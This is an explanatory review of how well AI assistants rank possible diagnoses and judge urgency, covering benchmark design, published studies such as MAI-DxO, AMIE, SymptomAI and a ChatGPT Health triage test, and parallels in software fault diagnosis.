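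The new version has rules based on each patient's symptoms. For instance, black stools or vomiting blood now make a case serious whatever the diagnosis. It also excludes cases whose summaries don't contain enough information to decide, about a quarter of the adults in the dataset's test group. On a first set of 250 new cases, the rules failed three of the criteria the developers had set in advance. The developers then excluded the group that caused most of the problems. On a second new set, the benchmark agreed with the reference in 196 of 203 decided cases (96.6%).

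That agreement is probably higher than it would be in a clinic, because the excluded cases are harder. In the audit, 27.0% of answers to the excluded cases were unsafe according to the reference, compared with 14.8% for the remaining cases. The reference also came partly from Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which rank second and fourth on the benchmark, and clinicians have not finished checking it.

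### A test procedure

Before looking at any model's answers, the developer of a test for ranked lists should write down who will read the list, what they will decide and how many items they will see, then choose measures that suit that use. It helps to try the measures first on deliberately bad lists, such as one that names only reflux, one that names every emergency and one that reverses a good order. If a bad list scores higher than a good one, the measure is wrong for that use.

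Probability and stakes need separate scores. For probability, the developer can use top-k accuracy and a calibration check. For stakes, the developer should report recall of must-not-miss conditions alongside the false-alarm rate. *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* gives an example of harmful errors that a diagnostic accuracy score misses. Its strongest group of individual models gave the right diagnosis in 90.8% of cases, but an AI judge found potential harm in 22.5% of their answers. The grading rules counted every wrong diagnosis as harmful, so about 13% of the answers combined a correct diagnosis with some other harmful error or omission.

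Dangerous conditions are rare, so the test set usually needs a higher proportion of them than a clinic would see. Even 40 dissections give only a rough estimate of recall. If the list includes dissection for 36 of them, the true recall could plausibly be from 77% to 96%. The developer then has to recalculate what share of flags would be false alarms if serious cases were as rare as they are in practice. Suppose an adviser flags 90% of serious cases and 20% of harmless ones. If half of the test cases are serious, 82% of its flags are correct, but in a population where 1% of people are seriously ill, only about 4% of its flags are correct.

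The next step is to test pairs of cases that differ only in how likely a cause is, or only in how much harm it would do, as in the tests of whether a model's stated order is its real one. An average over unrelated cases can't separate likelihood from harm, because likely causes tend to be mild. Some pairs should keep the diagnosis the same and change details about the patient, such as anaemia with and without black stools. An adviser that responds the same way to both has the fault that the MedSafe-Dx audit found in its own benchmark.

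Finally, the developer has to test what readers do with the list by randomly assigning them different orders or formats. With about 350 readers per group, such an experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70% in the share who would go to a hospital. Some participants should get a case that doesn't need a hospital, because otherwise the most frightening list would look like the best one.

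## How well AI assistants rank possibilities

Most tests of AI systems' differential diagnoses score only whether the correct diagnosis is on the list or ranked first. Some studies also count dangerous omissions or test whether the model's advice is urgent enough.

### Did models fail 80% of differentials?

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models, ranging from Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus, on 29 written cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case revealed the patient's details in stages and asked for a differential (a list of possible diagnoses), then tests, a final diagnosis and treatment. The models did worst on the differential, where failure rates were often above 80%. Once they had all the information, every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time,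 according to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that led the study.

The questions asked the model to select every option that applied, and an answer counted as a "failure" if it missed a correct option or included a wrong one. For example, a model that judged each of ten options correctly 85% of the time, independently of the rest, would get the whole question right only 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 20% of the time, so its failure rate would be about 80%.

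The paper's other results suggest that the models were much better than the failure rates imply. Their overall accuracy was between 81% and 90%, and accuracy on differentials was only about 8 percentage points lower than on questions about tests. Rao and colleagues also calculated a combined score from each model's accuracy on the five types of question. They plotted the five accuracies on a five-sided chart and divided the area inside by the area for a perfect model. If the accuracies in order around the chart are a₁ to a₅, the score is

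(a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁) / 5.

Grok 4 had the highest score, 0.78. A model with an accuracy of x on differentials and 100% on everything else would score (3 + 2x) / 5, so Grok 4's accuracy on differentials must have been at least 45%.

The scoring also ignored order and gave every error the same weight. Leaving out a dissection counted the same as adding one unnecessary harmless condition. Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on a single answer too early. They may be right, but the failure rate isn't enough to show it, because a model that lists too many conditions also fails.

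The researchers left optional reasoning settings off and didn't give the same cases to doctors. Models designed for reasoning had an average combined score of 0.76, compared with 0.67 for the others. Newer versions have replaced the leading models in the study, so its failure rates are a poor estimate of how often a current assistant leaves something important off a list.

### How often does the right answer come first?

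*Superhuman performance of a large language model* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's o1-preview on 143 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. The correct diagnosis was on the model's list in 78.3% of cases and first in 52%. So when the model listed the correct diagnosis, it ranked another one higher about a third of the time.

An older model had a similar problem. *Harnessing the open access version of ChatGPT for enhanced clinical opinions* tested ChatGPT-3.5 on forty cases from the same journal. Its lists averaged about seven items and included the correct diagnosis in 17 cases. When asked to narrow each list to the most likely diagnosis, the model dropped the correct one in 6 of those 17 cases, again about a third. The newer model found the correct diagnosis far more often, but the figures don't show that it was better at putting that diagnosis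 first. With only 17 relevant cases in the older study, a real improvement could easily have been missed.

Not all of these were mistakes in ranking, because the journal chooses instructive cases, and the answer is often a surprise.

Ordinary cases are a better test of ranking. Brodeur and colleagues also used the records of 79 emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. A later model, o1, and two experienced physicians each wrote a differential for every patient at three stages of care. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing their source. The table shows how often each list contained the exact diagnosis or a very close one.

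| Stage | o1 | First physician | Second physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival and triage | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| Examination by an emergency doctor | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission to the hospital | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

The model's lead over the better physician was largest at triage, when there was least information and a wrong priority could do the most harm. The study appeared in Science in April 2026. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) gives slightly different final figures of 67% for the model and 55% for physicians. These scores measure how often each named the right disease, but Brodeur and colleagues point out that emergency decisions are often about how urgently to act and where to send the patient, which a doctor can get right without a diagnosis.

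Microsoft's MAI-DxO goes beyond listing possibilities by asking questions and ordering tests in a simulated case until it is ready to give one diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports on a study published in Science in October. MAI-DxO was right on 83% of very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and the physicians scored 47%. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish any effect on patients, and that a hospital study is planned.

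How AI compares with doctors depends on what the doctors are allowed to use. In an earlier version of the research, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, 2025) banned physicians from using search engines or other outside sources, and the physicians' accuracy was only 20%. The ban kept them from finding the published cases online, but it also took away tools that doctors normally have.

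Accuracy can vary between assistants even on everyday complaints. *Comparative Expert Evaluation of Multimodal Large Language Models for Pediatric Rash Diagnosis*, a small test from September 2026, used 15 cases of children with rashes. ChatGPT named the correct diagnosis as the most likely in 9 cases, Gemini in 12 and Grok in 13. Each assistant answered each case only once, so the test can't establish which is best. But at least one of the three was wrong in 9 of the 15 cases, so a parent who asked two assistants might well get different diagnoses at the top of their lists.

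### Do the lists include the dangerous conditions?

Brodeur and colleagues are unusual in measuring this separately. They gave o1-preview 20 teaching cases and asked for a "prioritized" differential diagnosis with reasons. Physicians gave 78 of the model's 80 answers full marks for reasoning. In an earlier study, experienced physicians received full marks on 28 of 80.

The researchers then measured what share of the "cannot-miss" diagnoses the model had listed from the triage information alone. Its median was 92%, not significantly higher than that of GPT-4, experienced physicians or trainees. In a quarter of the cases, it listed about 62% or fewer. Only 18 cases had a cannot-miss diagnosis, so the study could have been too small to detect a moderate advantage. But the model had a very large lead in reasoning quality, and a developer who looked only at that score might have assumed it was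 equally good at spotting dangers.

o1-preview did not clearly improve on GPT-4 at estimating probabilities either. Brodeur and colleagues compared both models with 553 clinicians on five common problems, asking how likely a disease was before and after a test. The two models gave similar estimates, except that o1-preview was closer to the reference values for a heart stress test. Expected harm depends on these estimates, so a model can get better at naming diseases without getting better at ranking them by expected harm.

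The model was much stronger at deciding what to do next. On five patient-management cases, its median score was 86%, compared with 42% for GPT-4 and 34% for physicians using ordinary resources. If that result holds for more cases, an assistant's list of actions may be more useful than its list of causes.

MAI-DxO's design favors ordering diagnoses by probability. In the version that Nori and colleagues describe, one language model plays five doctors. The first keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding. The second chooses the tests that best distinguish the leading diagnoses, and the third looks for evidence against the most likely one. The fourth argues for cheaper tests and can veto expensive ones that are unlikely to reveal much, while the fifth checks the panel's work for consistency. None of them is specifically assigned to look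 for dangerous conditions.

For the chest-pain patient, the list would contain reflux, muscle pain and coronary syndrome but omit embolism and dissection, which together account for half of the expected harm. The third doctor might still raise them, but the fourth could object to a costly scan for a condition with a probability of 4%. Adding a sixth role to keep a list of must-not-miss conditions would be simple. The system in the October study may differ from this one.

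Nori and colleagues acknowledge that none of the benchmark's 304 cases involved a healthy person or a harmless illness, so they couldn't measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a serious disease in someone who didn't have one. They also say that a practical system would need to consider the risks of each test and the delay before its results, neither of which affected the score.

The panel was good at choosing which check to do first. One patient hospitalized for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3, working alone, suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and an EEG, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. When the same model played the panel, the system considered poisons available in a hospital and asked the patient about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests. The patient admitted drinking it, and a blood test confirmed the diagnosis.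 The total cost was $795.

### Tests with real patients

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), Google's conversational system, AMIE, interviewed patients at a Boston clinic by text about their symptoms up to five days before an urgent care visit. A physician watched every conversation live, ready to step in if the patient's safety was at risk. Each patient's own doctor received the transcript and a summary before the visit.

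Intelligibberish's *Google's Diagnostic AI Passes First Real-World Clinical Test With Zero Safety Incidents* (2026) reports on a study of AMIE with 100 patients. AMIE's top seven possibilities included the final diagnosis in 88 of 98 cases (90%), and its top three included it in 75%. For about one patient in seven, the correct diagnosis was therefore ranked between fourth and seventh, where a hurried reader might have missed it.

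These results provide little evidence about emergencies, because someone whose visit can wait several days is unlikely to have a heart attack or a dissection. The patients were also younger and more comfortable with technology than the clinic's usual patients. Google Research describes the study as a first step beyond simulated consultations.

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) was a much larger study, run in the Fitbit app. It randomly assigned 13,917 people in the United States to discuss their symptoms with one of five versions of an assistant built on Google's Gemini. The basic version, which used Gemini 2.0 Flash, let the user lead the conversation, while the other four interviewed the user in different ways. Later, 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis from a health professional. On average, the interviewing versions were 27.6% more accurate than the basic one at including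 that diagnosis in the first five possibilities.

It didn't seem to matter whether the interview followed the standard questions that doctors learn. Versions that followed them were accurate in 77.5% of cases, and versions that chose their own questions were accurate in 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. The improvement came from getting more information before producing a list.

For 517 conversations, clinicians read the transcript and wrote their own lists of five. Another clinician then compared the lists without knowing whose they were. SymptomAI's list was the favorite in just over half the cases, compared with the third expected by chance. It also included the reported diagnosis more often than the clinicians' lists did. The advantage came from conversations where the clinicians were unsure, with little difference where they were confident. But the clinicians had to rely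 on the assistant's questions and might have learned more by asking their own.

The top-five score doesn't account for the order of the diagnoses or how dangerous they are. A system could therefore score well by recognizing colds, sprains and infections, which matter to most users, even if it couldn't recognize a dissection. Still, SymptomAI's participants had the illnesses that people ask about, unlike the carefully chosen patients in the New England Journal of Medicine.

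### Is the advice urgent enough?

An assistant can name the right disease and still send the patient to the wrong place for care. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for medical questions, in January 2026. Soon afterwards, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested it in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They used 60 cases written by clinicians, from minor complaints to emergencies, and obtained 960 answers by varying details such as the patient's sex and whether relatives played down the symptoms.

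| Type of error | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Emergencies with advice that was not urgent enough | 52% |
| Nonurgent cases with advice that was too urgent | 65% |

ChatGPT Health handled classic emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions well. Many of its mistakes involved conditions that were getting worse but didn't yet look dramatic. For example, it told some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication, to see a doctor within a day or two instead of going to an emergency department. In borderline cases, its advice was much more likely to change if a friend or relative had said the symptoms were nothing serious.

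Both error rates are well above the 5% and 35% that triage research generally accepts. Making the assistant more cautious about everything would reduce the first error but increase the second. To reduce both, it would have to get better at distinguishing serious cases from harmless ones.

OpenAI replied that the study didn't reflect how people normally use ChatGPT Health, and that the company regularly updates the model. Other researchers examined the first objection in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (2026). In the original test, the assistant had to choose one of four urgency levels and couldn't ask questions. The new study gave a smaller set of cases to five other models, both in that format and as ordinary messages from a patient. Overall accuracy was about six percentage points higher with ordinary messages. For a severe asthma attack, some models usually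 picked an option that wasn't urgent enough, yet recommended emergency care when they could answer in their own words.

This is a good reason to distrust the exact figure of 52%, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe, because the second study tested other models. Six points would also close only a small part of the gap. A fairer test would let patients and the assistant talk normally, then have clinicians judge how the patients would have understood the advice.

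### What happens when people use a chatbot themselves?

The clearest evidence about readers comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), a randomized experiment by Bean and colleagues. They gave 1,298 UK adults written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some participants used a chatbot built on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever source they would normally choose, such as a search engine.

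When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in at most 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

The models lost some accuracy because people left out important details. In the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition only about two thirds of the time. Breda and colleagues attribute most of the decline in this experiment to incomplete or inaccurate information from users. Interviews like SymptomAI's should help with that.

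But about as much accuracy was lost after the model had mentioned the right condition. Participants left that condition out of their final answer roughly half of the time. The chatbots usually suggested more than one possibility, most of the suggestions were wrong, and participants had to decide which to believe. Someone who doesn't know what a gallstone attack feels like has little basis for choosing it over indigestion. If the list doesn't include the findings that support each item, or the reason the first one is ranked first, the reader may choose the most familiar name.

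Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain to chatbots in similar terms, but one received advice to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care. The second participant would have been safe even without remembering the condition's name.

The participants were imagining symptoms, and someone in real pain might read more carefully or less. The three models date from 2024, and current ones generate better questions. But a more accurate model would not necessarily stop readers from overlooking correct answers, as they often did in this experiment.

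SymptomAI's results don't settle this, although its participants had real symptoms. Its top-five accuracy of 77.7% can't be compared directly with the other study's 34.5%, because the first figure is for the assistant's list and the second is for what people concluded after a conversation. Breda and colleagues asked participants how satisfied they were and what a health professional later diagnosed, but not which possibility they believed or what they planned to do about it. Comparing the two studies would require those answers too.

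### Advice outside medicine

Software faults offer a close parallel, because engineers can usually establish the cause afterwards. *OpenRCA* (2025) tests whether models can diagnose 335 failures in large computer systems from the systems' logs and measurements. A model gets credit for a case only if every requested detail is correct, such as the faulty component, the reason and the time. The best model in the original test solved about 11% of the cases. In February 2026, Anthropic reported about 35% for Claude Opus 4.6. Like the strict scores for medical differentials, these scores give no credit for a list with the real fault in second place, even though an engineer with that list might fix the fault within minutes.

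AI security agents have also been tested on rating the severity of flaws, and maintainers often thought their ratings were too high. In the ChatGPT Health test, however, emergencies seem to have been underrated more often than a general tendency to exaggerate would predict. An adviser's bias in one field is therefore a poor guide to its bias in another.

Legal and financial advice is harder to test than medical advice. A patient eventually gets a diagnosis, but most of the risks in a contract or an investment never happen, even when the adviser was right to mention them. A test would need either a very large number of past cases or experts who agree on which risks deserved to come first. Experts could judge severity fairly easily from how much the client stood to lose, but they would find it harder to say whether a lawsuit that never came had a probability of 2% or 10%.

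### Do assistants say how their lists are ordered?

The studies of MAI-DxO, AMIE and SymptomAI report how often the systems found the right diagnosis, but not how often their answers explained the order of the possibilities. In SymptomAI's blinded comparison, the researchers cut each list down to numbered names, which made it harder for clinicians to guess which list came from the AI. This also removed any statement that the most likely diagnosis came first, any warning beside a dangerous one, and any advice about when to get help. The clinicians' preference for SymptomAI therefore reflects its choice of diagnoses and perhaps their order, but not how it explained them.

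Prompts often leave the order vague too. Brodeur and colleagues asked for a "prioritized" differential, which could mean starting with the most likely condition or with the one to exclude first. Either order would be correct, but unless the answer specifies which one it uses, a grader can't tell a sensible severity order from a bad probability order.

Researchers could answer part of this question without a new trial. Breda and colleagues are making SymptomAI's conversations and the clinicians' evaluations available to qualified researchers, with identifying details removed. The evaluations record the position of the reported diagnosis in each list, not just whether it was in the top five. Researchers could count how many answers stated an ordering principle, check whether the order followed it, and see how far down the serious diagnoses were. They would still need a randomized experiment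 to find out whether a different order would have changed what people did.
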